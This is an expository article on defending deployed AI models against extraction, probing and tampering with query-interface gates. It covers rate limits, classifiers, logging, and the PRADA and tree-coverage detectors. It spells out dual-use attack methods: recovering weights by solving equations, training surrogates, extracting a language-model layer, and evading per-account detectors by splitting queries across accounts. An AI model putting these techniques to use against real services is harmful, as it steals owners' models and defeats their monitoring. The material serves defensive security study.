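# Protecting deployed AI models from theft and tampering with monitoring and blocking components

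## What a deployed model exposes and how it is attacked

Companies that train artificial intelligence (AI) models often keep the finished model on their own servers and sell access to it. A customer sends a query and pays for the answer without receiving the model. This only partly protects an expensive asset, because every answer reveals some information about the model. A person who collects enough answers can build a copy or find inputs on which the model fails. One defence is a gate, a set of components around the model that inspect queries and answers and can block, slow or alter them.

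The model is usually one part of a larger software system that also handles accounts, payments and storage. The term "AI module" refers to the trained model within that system. It contains the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an answer. Customers reach the AI module through a query interface, typically an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual commercial arrangement, in which the provider charges per query and customers see inputs and outputs but not the model's architecture or parameters.

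How much an attacker can learn from a model's answer depends on the answer's form. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories, may return only a label such as "spam", or it may add a confidence value such as 0.97. A language model returns text, and some interfaces add the probabilities of candidate words. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) found that cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML all returned high-precision confidence values, which are useful to both customers and attackers, along with the label.

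An owner wants to keep the weights secret, to stop others from reproducing the model's behaviour, and to keep the model working correctly for its users. Weights and behaviour are costly to create. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) cites a Google model with 340 million parameters that cost $61,000 in hardware per training run, a tiny sum by 2026 standards, and notes that the search for a good design often costs more than the final run. Correct operation matters because a fraud detector that outsiders can steer has little value to the bank that runs it.

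### Four threats

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, sorts attacks partly by whether the attacker controls the queries, the training data, the model's parameters or its source code. For a deployed AI module, this leaves four threats, each of which takes a different route and needs a different defence.

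**Extraction** means copying a model's behaviour or parameters by querying it and using the answers. The attacker may need only an ordinary account. The most obvious motive is money. In 2016 Google set a minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 queries for models that their owners offered to other users, and an attacker with a copy can query it without paying that fee. Extraction can also make it easier to reconstruct private training data. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with a face-recognition model trained on photographs of 40 people. An earlier attack would have needed around 800,000 queries to reconstruct recognisable faces of all 40. They extracted the model with 41,216 queries, about a twentieth as many, and then used the copy to reconstruct equally good pictures offline.

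In a **probing attack**, the attacker sends many slightly changed versions of one input to find one that the model gets wrong. *A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (Kumar and Mehta, 2017) reproduces a well-known example in which an image classifier labels a photograph of a school bus as an ostrich, although the photograph was altered so faintly that a person still sees a school bus. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate the alteration, but one who has only the query interface must search for it. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent techniques typically succeed with fewer than 1,000 queries. Researchers have also found altered inputs in real use. They examined 4,600 samples that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 that attackers had modified to mislead it, mostly by simple image editing.

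**Tampering** with the data or files that define the model causes the same kind of harm more slowly. Microsoft released its chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 and took it down in less than a day, after users taught it to post racist and sexist messages. At about the same time, attackers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter in their favour. In another case, people submitted near-identical samples of one ransomware family to a virus-sharing platform, which led the VirusTotal service to misclassify that family. Vassilev and colleagues point out that all of these systems kept learning from the data they received. A model whose weights stay fixed after release does not have that weakness, but a supplier can still give its owner a file containing malicious code or altered parameters.

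The remaining threat is **theft of the weights from the servers**. This is an ordinary computer break-in, which Vassilev and colleagues leave to traditional cybersecurity.

Monitoring and blocking components at the query interface have a chance to catch extraction and probing attacks, which have to pass through it. They can't catch a thief who copies the weights from storage, because that requires no queries. Tampering goes through the interface only when the model learns from its users.

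### Extraction by solving equations

An attacker can extract a simple model with school algebra. Logistic regression, a common method for yes-or-no predictions, multiplies each feature of the input by a weight, adds the products to a constant called the intercept, and converts the total into a probability. The probability for an input x is σ(w·x + β), where w holds the weights, β is the intercept, and σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the model returns this probability p as a confidence value, the attacker can compute the log-odds ln(p/(1 − p)), which equal w·x + β. Each such answer therefore gives the attacker a linear equation in the unknown weights and intercept.

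Take a model with two features and three secret numbers: an intercept β and weights w₁ and w₂. An extractor sends three queries.

| Query | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.818 | 1.5 | β + w₁ = 1.5 |
| (0, 1) | 0.182 | −1.5 | β + w₂ = −1.5 |

The intercept is 0.5 and the weights are 1 and −2. The copy now works even on inputs that nobody has sent to the original. For (1, 1), the total is 0.5 + 1 − 2 = −0.5, which gives a probability of 0.378, the same as the original would return. Rounding to three decimals leaves an error of at most about 0.005 in the recovered numbers here, and the error shrinks as the interface returns more decimals.

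The same reasoning covers any number of features. With d features there are d + 1 unknowns, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that d + 1 queries are necessary and sufficient, as long as no query repeats information the others supply. Their test models took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. The copies gave the same label as the originals on every input tested, and the probabilities differed by less than one part in a billion. On Google's platform such an attack would have cost under ten cents. They also ran the attack on Amazon's live service, against models they had trained in their own accounts as stand-ins for a victim's. One extraction took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and another took 1,485 queries and 149 seconds. The price of the attack does not depend on how much data the owner used for training, which is a problem for any business that hopes to recover its training costs through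 query fees.

Neural networks are harder to copy because their equations are nonlinear and the attacker has to solve them approximately. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, one query per parameter produced a copy that agreed with the original on 98.7% of test inputs, and five times as many queries raised agreement to 99.96%. Returning only labels makes extraction harder, but Tramèr and colleagues still extracted close copies of several kinds of model from labels alone, using up to 100 times more queries.

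*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) lists several obstacles to using the equation-based methods on today's large language models. These models take in pieces of text, which cannot be changed by tiny amounts as numbers can. They contain components that the methods cannot handle, they are orders of magnitude larger than any network extracted in this way, and their interfaces return numbers of limited precision. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues still recovered one complete layer from each of two commercial models. The last layer of a language model turns a fairly short list of internal numbers into a much longer list of scores, one for each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. The scores can therefore vary in only as many independent ways as the short list allows. In the open model Pythia-1.4B, once an observer has collected 2,048 full lists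 of scores, every further list is a combination of earlier ones, which reveals that the model's width, the length of the short list, is 2,048. A further calculation yields the layer itself, up to a change of coordinates.

With this method, Carlini and colleagues extracted the final layer of OpenAI's ada and babbage models for under $20, and they estimated that extracting the corresponding layer of gpt-3.5-turbo would cost less than $2,000 in queries. They told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to make the attack harder. One layer is a small part of a model, but the result showed that a production interface can reveal some of a model's parameters.

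An attacker also cannot determine a model's exact weights from queries alone. Jagielski and colleagues observe that in a common type of network, one can double the weights that lead into a neuron and halve the weights that lead out without changing any answer. Many different sets of weights therefore produce identical behaviour, and an attacker cannot tell which set the owner holds. At best, the attacker can extract a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same output for every input. Jagielski and colleagues also construct networks for which even this requires a number of queries that grows exponentially with the network's width.

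### Training a surrogate

Attackers usually copy a large model's behaviour rather than its weights, by training a surrogate, a new model that learns from the original's answers. *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes complete recovery of the parameters as impractical for models with billions of them, and divides the extractor's work into three phases: preparing queries, sending them and recording the answers, and training the surrogate on the recorded pairs. Formally, given queries x₁ to x_N and an original model M, the extractor looks for the model M′ that minimises the sum of L(M′(xᵢ), M(xᵢ)) over all N queries, where L measures how far two answers differ. This is ordinary machine learning, with the original model's answers used as the correct ones. The extractor does not need to know the original's architecture,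 and can start from a smaller model that someone else has already trained on general text.

The attacker saves on labels and worked answers, which are often the expensive part of a training set. Jagielski and colleagues attacked an image classifier that its owner had trained on a billion labelled, proprietary images. They used part of a public collection of 1.3 million images, without its labels, and used the victim model's outputs as labels instead.

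Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes it as a widely used and legitimate method that lets AI companies make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. Distillation without the owner's permission counts as extraction, and in 2026 large providers reported extraction campaigns that ran to millions of exchanges. The training computation is the same with or without permission, so a gate has to rely on who is sending queries, how many they send and for what purpose.

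An attacker can copy a narrow skill with surprisingly few queries. *JUDGESTEALER* (Sun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) targeted the ability of language models to grade other models' answers, which companies use for testing and training. The attacks used budgets of roughly 300 and 2,000 queries against models including OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best copies reached 73.3% accuracy at scoring single answers, 87.0% at choosing the better of two, and 71.6% at ranking a list. These are the top results across several target models and data sets, and grading is only one of the many skills such models have. Still, 2,000 queries are few enough to go unnoticed in a busy corporate customer's traffic.

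### Capability and fidelity

How good a copy is depends on whether the extractor wants capability or fidelity. Capability means the copy solves the same tasks as well as the original does, which the research literature usually calls "task accuracy". Fidelity means it gives the same answers as the original, including the wrong ones. Jagielski and colleagues note that the two goals conflict whenever the original is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to repeat mistakes that a capable one should avoid.

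For example, suppose the original model answers 90 of 100 exam questions correctly. A surrogate that also answers 90 correctly but misses ten different questions has the same capability, but it agrees with the original on only 80 questions, so its fidelity is 80%. A second surrogate that gives the same 90 correct answers and repeats the original's ten wrong answers word for word has the same capability and 100% fidelity. A third that answers all 100 correctly is the most capable of the four models, but its fidelity is 90%.

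A company that wants a cheap competing product cares about capability, while an attacker who plans to study the copy in private and then attack the original cares about fidelity. Kumar and Mehta recount experiments in which researchers trained local substitutes for online classifiers and used them to craft misleading inputs. MetaMind's service misclassified 84% of these inputs, Google's 89% and Amazon's 96%. Most of the search for such inputs happens on the attacker's own computer, where no gate can observe it, so even an owner who worries only about probing attacks has a reason to watch for extraction.

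High fidelity is the harder goal for a surrogate. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites an experiment in which the attacker had all the training data and settings, yet the replica agreed with the original on at most 93.4% of inputs. Real attackers start with far less. This difficulty is somewhat reassuring for the owner of a fraud detector, but it does little to protect a company whose rival only wants a model that is about as good.

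### Terms for judging a detector

Most of the detectors in a gate compare queries with one another. For text, they can measure the distance between queries using embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that similar queries lie close together. In a simplified example with two numbers per query, "What are the symptoms of flu?" might become (0.90, 0.10), "How do I know if I have influenza?" (0.88, 0.15), and a request for a poem about snow (0.10, 0.95). The two flu questions share few words, yet they lie about 0.05 apart, while the poem request is more than twenty times as far from either. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, and a separate, fairly small model produces them.

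A detector's true positive rate is the share of attacks that it flags, and its false positive rate is the share of legitimate traffic that it flags. If a service has 1,000 honest accounts and ten extractors, a detector with a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags nine extractors and ten honest customers. More than half of its alarms are false, even though both rates look good. The share of false alarms grows as attacks become rarer, so small differences in the false positive rate often matter more to an operator than large differences in the true positive rate.

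An operator also learns little from a false positive rate without knowing whether it applies to single queries or to batches of them. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) reports that its detector flagged 0.3% of legitimate traffic windows, which are batches of 1,500 queries, from one account or many, that the detector assesses as a whole. A service that receives ten million queries a day would fill about 6,700 such windows and see about 20 false alarms. If the same rate applied to single queries, it would see 30,000.

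Both rates also depend on who is attacking. An adaptive attacker knows about the defence and changes behaviour to avoid it. If a detector flags 95% of attackers who are unaware of it and 40% of those who know how it works, 40% is the figure to plan with once its design becomes public. Vassilev and colleagues describe how researchers have repeatedly tested defences against weak attackers, and stronger attackers have later broken them. One team bypassed ten methods for detecting misleading inputs, and another circumvented 13 published defences. Vassilev and colleagues also warn that motivated, well-resourced attackers attempting extraction can get around query limits and the detection of suspicious queries, and they advise caution in relying on either.

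### Why one query reveals so little

Even an extractor who makes no effort to hide is hard to recognise from a single message. Any customer might have sent any of the three queries that copied the logistic model above, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Queries used to extract language models can look just as ordinary. Liu and colleagues point out that published extraction methods draw their queries from encyclopedia-style text, standard reading-comprehension questions or lists of medical questions, all of which resemble what honest users type. They call this problem query-level ambiguity. For example, a nurse might send exactly the same question about drug dosages as a script that will send thousands more and train a model on the replies. The difference is detectable only when a detector analyses many queries together, and even then Liu and colleagues expect no more than a weak shift away from what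 customers normally ask.

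## Where the gate sits and what it can see

A detector that compares many queries must store them and identify which ones belong together. Whether it can do either depends on where the gate sits between the user and the AI module, and on who operates the gate.

### One request, step by step

*Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (Sasidharan, Manoharan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the payments company PayPal handles requests to language models. More than 12,000 developers and hundreds of applications there use models from several vendors. PayPal built its gateway to control its own spending and sensitive data, so the gateway sits at the customer's end of the connection. A gate against extraction has a different purpose and sits at the provider's end, but the early steps in handling a request are much the same.

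The request first reaches an identity check, which verifies a credential such as a secret key, identifies the person or application it belongs to, and attaches that name to the request for later components. It can also determine whether this customer may use the requested model. PayPal's gateway gives the same "not found" reply for a model that does not exist and for one the caller may not use, so callers cannot find out which hidden models exist.

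A rate limiter receives the account name and a running count of the account's recent requests or spending. It passes the request on if the account is under its limit and returns an error otherwise, so it never needs to read the question. A limit slows extractors down but doesn't distinguish them well from busy customers. One workload at PayPal peaked at 60,000 requests a minute, and at that rate the 2,000 queries that Sun and colleagues used to copy a grading skill would take two seconds.

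The input check reads the text and can reject questions that are too long, look for known attack phrases, and mask personal details before passing the text on. These checks add little delay. *Spyre-Accelerated Retrieval-Augmented Generation on IBM LinuxONE* (2026), a design for a company's document-search system, puts the total delay from login, rate limits and input checks at a millisecond or two.

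Unlike an ordinary business gateway, a gate that must catch extraction or probing attacks needs a query store. The store receives each question, usually as an embedding, with the account name and the time. A detector compares the new entry with earlier ones and produces a score, which the gate uses to decide whether to pass the question to the AI module.

The module's answer then goes to an output check, which can release, block or alter it. This check works better when it also receives the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested this at Anthropic on filters for content about chemical, biological and similar weapons. Testers found 0.0187 serious weaknesses per thousand attack queries when one classifier checked questions and another checked answers without the questions. They found 0.0089 when a single classifier checked each answer alongside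 its question, though this system needed 50% more computation.

Every step also sends a record to the log. PayPal's first design held these records in a queue in memory and lost some without warning when the queue filled up, a server shut down, or a client disconnected early. PayPal then moved logging to the proxy, the program that handles the network connection, which now writes a record even for requests that the gateway rejects. A detector that works from the log will miss any query whose record was lost. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) recommends also recording how far each query's embedding lies from normal traffic, which would help a reviewer decide which queries to examine first.

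The last step is a review hours or days later, such as the one Microsoft describes for the OpenAI models on its Azure cloud. Classifiers score harmful content, and other software looks for patterns in each customer's use over time. An AI model then reviews a sample of the suspicious material, and an employee may step in if the automated result is too uncertain. If the review confirms abuse, Microsoft emails the customer, who usually gets a chance to explain or fix the problem before losing access. The system looks for breaches of Microsoft's code of conduct, but a similar procedure would suit extraction, where evidence builds up slowly.

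The simpler of these steps add little delay. In a benchmark with a simulated model that took 110 milliseconds to respond, PayPal's gateway added a median of 4 milliseconds, and 99% of requests took at most 11 milliseconds longer. Those figures cover identity, routing and credentials, but not content checks or the processing of answers, which are the slow parts of a gate.

### Inline or after the fact

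An inline component holds traffic until it has made a decision, while an after-the-fact component reads a copy as the original moves on. Microsoft's *Content streaming* offers customers both versions of a harmful-content filter. The default version collects a chunk of the answer, checks it and then releases it. The asynchronous version shows the answer as the model writes it and sends any warning later, within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage. The customer's application then has to remove text that the user may already have read.

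Inline detection can block an answer before an extractor saves it, after which nobody can take it back, but it has to judge the first few queries with almost no evidence. If an extractor plans to collect 200,000 answers at 10,000 a day, a review that identifies the account after three days leaves the extractor with 30,000 answers, or 15% of the plan. Such a review may well be good enough against large campaigns, and it spares honest customers a hasty decision, but it is useless for protecting a small logistic model that an attacker can copy with 41 queries.

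Most gates can both hold requests for checking and copy traffic for separate monitoring. PayPal's gateway holds each request while it checks access and spending, and sends a copy of the traffic to a separate metrics service that cannot delay requests. Sasidharan and colleagues also run new rules in "shadow mode" first, in which the gateway records what it would have blocked but lets the request through. An operator of an extraction detector could do the same to measure its false positive rate on real customers before blocking any of them.

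### What to remember, and about whom

A stateless component checks each query on its own. It needs no storage, and any server can run a copy independently. This works for checking a key or the length of a question, but a single extraction query looks ordinary, so a component that detects extraction has to be stateful and keep earlier queries.

Storage is affordable. An embedding of 768 numbers at four bytes each takes about 3 kilobytes, so a service with ten million queries a day would add about 31 gigabytes a day, or a little under a terabyte a month. The bigger difficulties are comparing each new query with the stored ones quickly enough and keeping a record of what customers asked, which some customers will not accept.

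The operator must also choose between a separate memory for each account and one for the whole service. Separate memories are small and quick to search, and an alarm identifies a particular customer. They work badly against an attacker with many accounts. If the attacker spreads 2,000 queries evenly across 100 accounts, each memory holds only 20.

A global memory holds all 2,000 queries, but also everyone else's traffic. Thousands of honest people ask about flu symptoms in January, and a detector that looks for similar queries has to avoid treating them as one attacker. Alarms are also harder to act on, because if a suspicious window contains 1,500 queries from 300 accounts, the operator still has to find out which accounts are responsible. Per-account memory is therefore a reasonable first layer, and global memory is worth these drawbacks where an attacker can easily open more accounts.

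### When the gate breaks

Every component fails sometimes, so the operator has to decide in advance whether a failed gate will stop requests (failing closed) or let them through unchecked (failing open).

PayPal's gateway rejects requests when the service that checks access is down, and it does not send text to the vendor if a check for sensitive data cannot finish. If the metrics service is down, traffic continues as normal. Sasidharan and colleagues argue that an access rule does little good if it stops applying during an outage, whereas a fault in the measuring equipment should not cut off users. Microsoft, by contrast, lets requests complete unfiltered when Azure's content filter is down or too slow, and the response includes an error message so that the customer's software can detect this.

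Failing open is easier to justify for an extraction detector than for a filter against dangerous content, because a single dangerous answer can do the harm. A large extraction campaign can get only a small part of what it needs in an hour without detection, and the detector can check the log afterwards. That later check requires logging to continue while the detector is down, so logging should not depend on the detector.

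### A cheap check for everyone, a costly one for a few

Checking every request thoroughly can take a large fraction of the compute used by the model itself. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first constitutional classifiers, which screen conversations for weapons-related and similar content, added 23.7% to computing costs and raised refusals of harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points. The new version has two stages. A lightweight classifier screens every exchange, meaning a question with its answer, and passes suspicious ones to a classifier that uses more compute.

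The average compute per exchange is what stage one uses, plus what stage two uses multiplied by the share of exchanges that reach it. If stage one uses 1 unit, stage two uses 20 and 5% of exchanges reach stage two, the average is 1 + 0.05 × 20 = 2 units, compared with 20 for running the stage-two classifier on everything. If 30% reached stage two, the average would be 7.

Stage one can escalate exchanges on weak evidence because a false alarm uses some extra computation but does not turn a customer away. In the final system, it sent about 550 of every 10,000 exchanges (5.5%) for a second check, and the system as a whole would have refused five (0.05%).

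Cunningham and colleagues reached this design in steps. In their first two-stage system, stage one was a language model that cost about a third as much as stage two, and about 10% of traffic went on to stage two. Taking stage one's cost as 1, the average cost was 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3. Stage one therefore accounted for 77% of the total, so any further large saving had to come from stage one.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced stage one with a linear probe, a logistic regression on numbers the protected model already computes while it writes its answer. For one open model with 27 billion parameters, they estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per word fragment, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many. When the probe escalates an exchange, the final score weights the probe's output at 0.55 and the larger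 classifier's at 0.45.

| System | Computation, relative to the last generation | Production traffic refused | Serious weaknesses per 1,000 attack queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation, separate input and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% | 0.0187 |
| One classifier that reads both sides | 150% | 0.038% | 0.0089 |
| Two stages, both separate language models | 27.8% | 0.036% | 0.0088 |
| Two stages, with the probe first | 3.5% | 0.050% | 0.0051 |

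According to Anthropic, the final system adds roughly 1% extra computation on Claude Opus 4 traffic. The 0.05% refusal rate comes from running the system in shadow mode on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, starting December 1, 2025. Anthropic presents this as an 87% drop from the original 0.38%. The drop is smaller when measured against the rebuilt version of the last generation, which refused only 0.073% in the table, and both intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The probe's clear gains were in reducing computation and resisting attacks.

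Stage two cannot catch an attack that stage one misses. If stage one flags 90% of attacks and stage two confirms 95% of those, the pair catches 85.5%. In the version without the probe, Cunningham and colleagues therefore set stage one's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from earlier tests.

An extraction detector could use the same structure, but its lightweight first stage would have to screen accounts or traffic windows instead of single exchanges, perhaps by volume and a few simple statistics, and leave the full comparison of embeddings for the suspicious ones. *Deletion Is Not Substitution* (2026) examines BARBICAN, a gateway that screens the inputs to AI systems that use outside tools. In its documented design, lightweight filters handle most traffic and a neural classifier judges only borderline cases, but the system's traces differed from that description. An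 operator should therefore measure how much live traffic is escalated before relying on the compute savings.

### What an intermediary hides

Only someone who runs the model can use a probe, and the company that developed the model often does not run it. ISACA, a professional association for IT governance and security, divides an AI application into a model side, with the weights and the protection against extraction, and a services side, with the API gateways and logs. When an organisation buys a model as a service, the vendor maintains most of the model side and the buyer maintains the services side. The vendor may then have the extraction detector while the buyer has the records that identify users.

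Suppose a reseller has 5,000 users who send 500,000 queries a week through its single account with the provider, and one of them is an extractor who sends 10,000. The provider sees one large customer with varied traffic, only 2% of which comes from the extractor. A per-account memory mixes all 5,000 users together, and blocking the account would cut off 4,999 honest ones. The reseller could attach a user identifier to each query, but the provider would have to trust it. *Use Risks & Safety monitoring in Azure OpenAI Studio (preview)* explains that when Microsoft's customers serve users of their own, its tool for finding abusive individuals also relies on user information that the customers send with their requests.

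Intermediaries with no bad intentions can also hide much from the provider. PayPal's gateway uses its own identity to reach cloud-hosted models, so requests from many developers can arrive under one name. For some applications, it also replaces personal details with realistic substitutes before the text leaves the company. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026) describes third-party gateways that may change a user's input, switch models or silently drop part of a long conversation. When a gateway alters the text, the provider's detector compares the altered versions instead of what users wrote.

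Cloud platforms can prevent a model's developer from seeing any of the queries sent to it. Microsoft states that the developers of models it hosts itself on Azure, including OpenAI, cannot obtain customers' prompts or answers. OpenAI therefore cannot compare Azure queries with those on its own API, and neither company sees the whole of a campaign that uses both. Microsoft's own monitoring can also be limited, because customers with highly sensitive data can apply to switch off storage and human review of their prompts. Automated review may continue, but Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human reviewers.

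Amazon's cloud business, AWS, has a similar arrangement on Bedrock, its platform for other companies' models. AWS copies each developer's software into accounts that the developer cannot enter, so the developer cannot see the logs, prompts or answers. *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* describes automated checks for misuse under a policy that normally keeps AWS's operators from reading the content too. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers can choose how much data AWS keeps in each region. Under the strictest setting, AWS writes no requests or responses to lasting storage, so there is no text to examine in a later review.

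AWS now makes an exception for certain models, requiring customers to accept a setting that lets it keep their data and share it with the model's developer. Securosis, a security research firm, accused AWS of breaking the promise that had led regulated companies to choose Bedrock. The complaint is fair from a customer's point of view. Better engineering won't remove the underlying conflict, because a developer needs to examine traffic to find extraction, and some customers pay specifically to prevent that.

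The developer loses the most control when the model runs on the user's own device. Queries never reach the developer's servers, so there is no gate to block, limit or log them. A user who can read the weights file can copy the model exactly instead of extracting it through queries.

### What published guidance covers

Until recently, developers could find very little advice on arranging these components. For *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) searched for guidance on the secure architecture of software that contains AI modules. They listed 20 organisations that practitioners consult, including the US standards institute NIST and the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA, and picked out 42 promising documents from eight of them. None of the documents contained architectural guidance.

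Academic work was only slightly more helpful. Schneider and colleagues kept three of 1,161 articles, all three of them reviews, and drew 16 guidelines from them. Only one guideline, to provide enough computing resources, appeared in more than one review. A few guidelines are relevant to a gate. Developers should offer a model through an API, instead of letting users run it themselves, to keep control of its use. They should also identify everyone who receives its outputs and record those outputs. The guideline on performance monitoring concerns falling accuracy, and no guideline recommends comparing queries to find an attacker. Schneider and colleagues were astonished that the large literature on attacks had produced so little advice on countermeasures.

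By February 2026, the research organisation RAND had published the *AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026), with controls for each phase of a system's life. For the operating phase, RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* recommends that companies with customer-facing products give each application its own API token with minimal privileges, validate inputs strictly, put gateways and firewalls in front of the service, and monitor for misuse. RAND lists extraction among the risks that such monitoring reduces.

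The lists have some odd gaps. They include automated anomaly detection with blocking for internal systems but not for customer-facing ones, where strangers send the queries. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* matches controls to specific threats, but the only control it lists for model theft is regular security assessments. It lists query monitoring as a control for manipulated inputs and similar attacks. The operating-phase lists also leave out how long to keep queries, whether to compare them across accounts, and whether to stop requests when a detector fails. Engineering accounts such as PayPal's are more useful for those decisions.

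## Detecting extraction from one account's queries

Researchers designed the first extraction detectors between 2017 and 2021, when most extraction research dealt with decision trees and image classifiers. Each detector stores an account's queries and computes a score from them. Later detectors for language models reuse parts of these designs, although two of the best-known designs did badly when researchers tested them on text in 2026.

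### Estimating what a user has learned

An owner worried about extraction would most like to know how good a copy of the model each customer could build from the answers received so far. Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues (2017) proposed a monitor that estimates this directly in *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (MLaaS stands for machine learning as a service). They worked with decision trees, models that reach a prediction through a series of simple questions, such as whether a loan applicant earns more than $40,000. Each path through the questions ends at a leaf, which holds the prediction.

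The monitor trains a separate tree on each account's queries and answers, much as an extractor would. It then measures how much the tree has learned, using entropy as the measure of how mixed a group is. If a share pᵢ of a group belongs to class i, the group's entropy is −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ. A group with a single class has an entropy of 0, and an even mix of two classes has an entropy of 1. A useful tree sorts examples into leaves that are less mixed than the whole set. Its information gain is the entropy of the whole set minus the average entropy of the leaves, weighted by their size. The monitor calculates this gain on labelled examples the owner supplies. The "extraction status" is the gain of the account's tree as a percentage of the gain of the owner's tree.

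Suppose the owner supplies eight past loan applications, four approved and four refused. Their entropy is 1, and the owner's tree separates them perfectly, for a gain of 1. The tree that the monitor trained on one customer's queries sorts them into two leaves of four. One leaf has three approved applications and one refused, and the other has three refused and one approved. Each leaf has an entropy of 0.81, so the gain is 0.19 and the extraction status is 19%. This tree classifies six of the eight applications (75%) correctly, so an owner choosing a warning level should not read the status as the accuracy of a copy.

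Training trees for every account takes a lot of computation, so a second version of the monitor stores only a summary of each account's queries. When the features are numbers, each leaf covers a rectangular region of possible inputs. The monitor records the lowest and highest value of each feature among the account's queries that reached the leaf. If a leaf covers ages 20 to 60 and incomes from $0 to $100,000, and an account's queries there range from age 30 to 50 and from $20,000 to $70,000, they span half of each range and so cover 25% of the region. The monitor adds up the coverage for each class and gives common classes more weight.

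Both versions can also estimate what several users know together. A service with 100 users has about 75 million possible groups of five, too many to check. The monitor therefore picks the user who has learned the most, then repeatedly adds the user whose queries contribute the most new information until the group has five members, which takes 490 evaluations. In a simulation with ten simultaneous extractors, after 1,000 queries from each, the monitor estimated an extraction status of 28% for a single user, 51% for a group of three and 69% for a group of five. The coverage version's estimates matched the real accuracy of the copies more closely. The information-gain version's estimates were too high at first because the monitor's tree made better use of the early queries than the attack did.

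All ten simulated users were attackers, so the experiment gives no false positive rate. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, suspect that the rate might be high, since a legitimate customer can explore a large part of the input space. A bank that runs its whole customer list through a credit model would do this. The search for groups also always returns the five users whose combined queries reveal the most about the model, whether or not they are colluding.

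The monitor's calculations depend on the structure of a decision tree, and Pal, Gupta and colleagues state in *Stateful Detection of Model Extraction Attacks* (2021) that the monitor cannot be extended to neural networks. Kesarwani and colleagues hoped to overcome this limitation with stand-in models, but a large language model provider would have to train one for every customer, which few could afford.

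### PRADA and the spacing of queries

PRADA, the detector that Juuti and colleagues built, measures how far apart an account's queries are, rather than estimating what the user knows. Many extraction attacks of the time started from a few real images and generated thousands more by changing them in controlled steps. Honest users mostly send pictures they happen to have. The distances between random points in a bounded space roughly follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, and Juuti and colleagues expected the distances between honest queries to follow a similar pattern. The distances between generated images should instead cluster around a few values.

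PRADA handles each query from an account as follows:

1. The AI module predicts a class for the query, such as "stop sign".
2. PRADA measures the distance from the query to each stored query of the same class and adds the smallest distance to a list. If the stored stop signs lie at distances 7, 5 and 9, it adds 5. For images, the distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between pixels.
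3. If the smallest distance exceeds a threshold, PRADA stores the query for later comparisons. The threshold is roughly the mean minus one standard deviation of the distances recorded for the stored queries, which keeps near-duplicates from filling the memory.
4. Once the list holds more than 100 distances, PRADA drops any that lie over three standard deviations from the mean and tests whether the rest follow a normal distribution. A poor fit raises an alarm.

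The test in the last step is the Shapiro–Wilk test, which computes

W = (Σ aᵢx₍ᵢ₎)² / Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here x₍ᵢ₎ is the i-th smallest distance, x̄ is the mean distance, and the aᵢ are published constants based on the values expected in a sorted sample from a normal distribution. W is close to 1 when the distances fit a normal distribution and lower when they do not. The owner chooses a threshold δ, and PRADA raises an alarm when W falls below it.

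Ten distances are too few for PRADA but enough to show the calculation:

| Account | Distances, sorted | W | Result at δ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest customer | 3.1, 3.8, 4.2, 4.6, 4.9, 5.1, 5.4, 5.8, 6.2, 6.9 | 0.997 | No alarm |
| Extractor | 2.0 (seven times), 4.5, 5.0, 5.5 | 0.64 | Alarm |

The customer's distances cluster around 5, with fewer on either side. Seven of the extractor's distances are identical because a program changed each image by the same amount. The other three come from the real photographs at the start of the attack.

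Juuti and colleagues tested PRADA with four attacks on two models, one that reads handwritten digits and one that recognises German traffic signs. On the digit model, PRADA detected two of the attacks after 120 to 140 queries, soon after they switched from real to generated images at query 100. It took 5,560 queries to detect an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, which began with thousands of random images, but that attack was also slow to produce a good copy. PRADA raised no false alarms at the thresholds used for the digit model.

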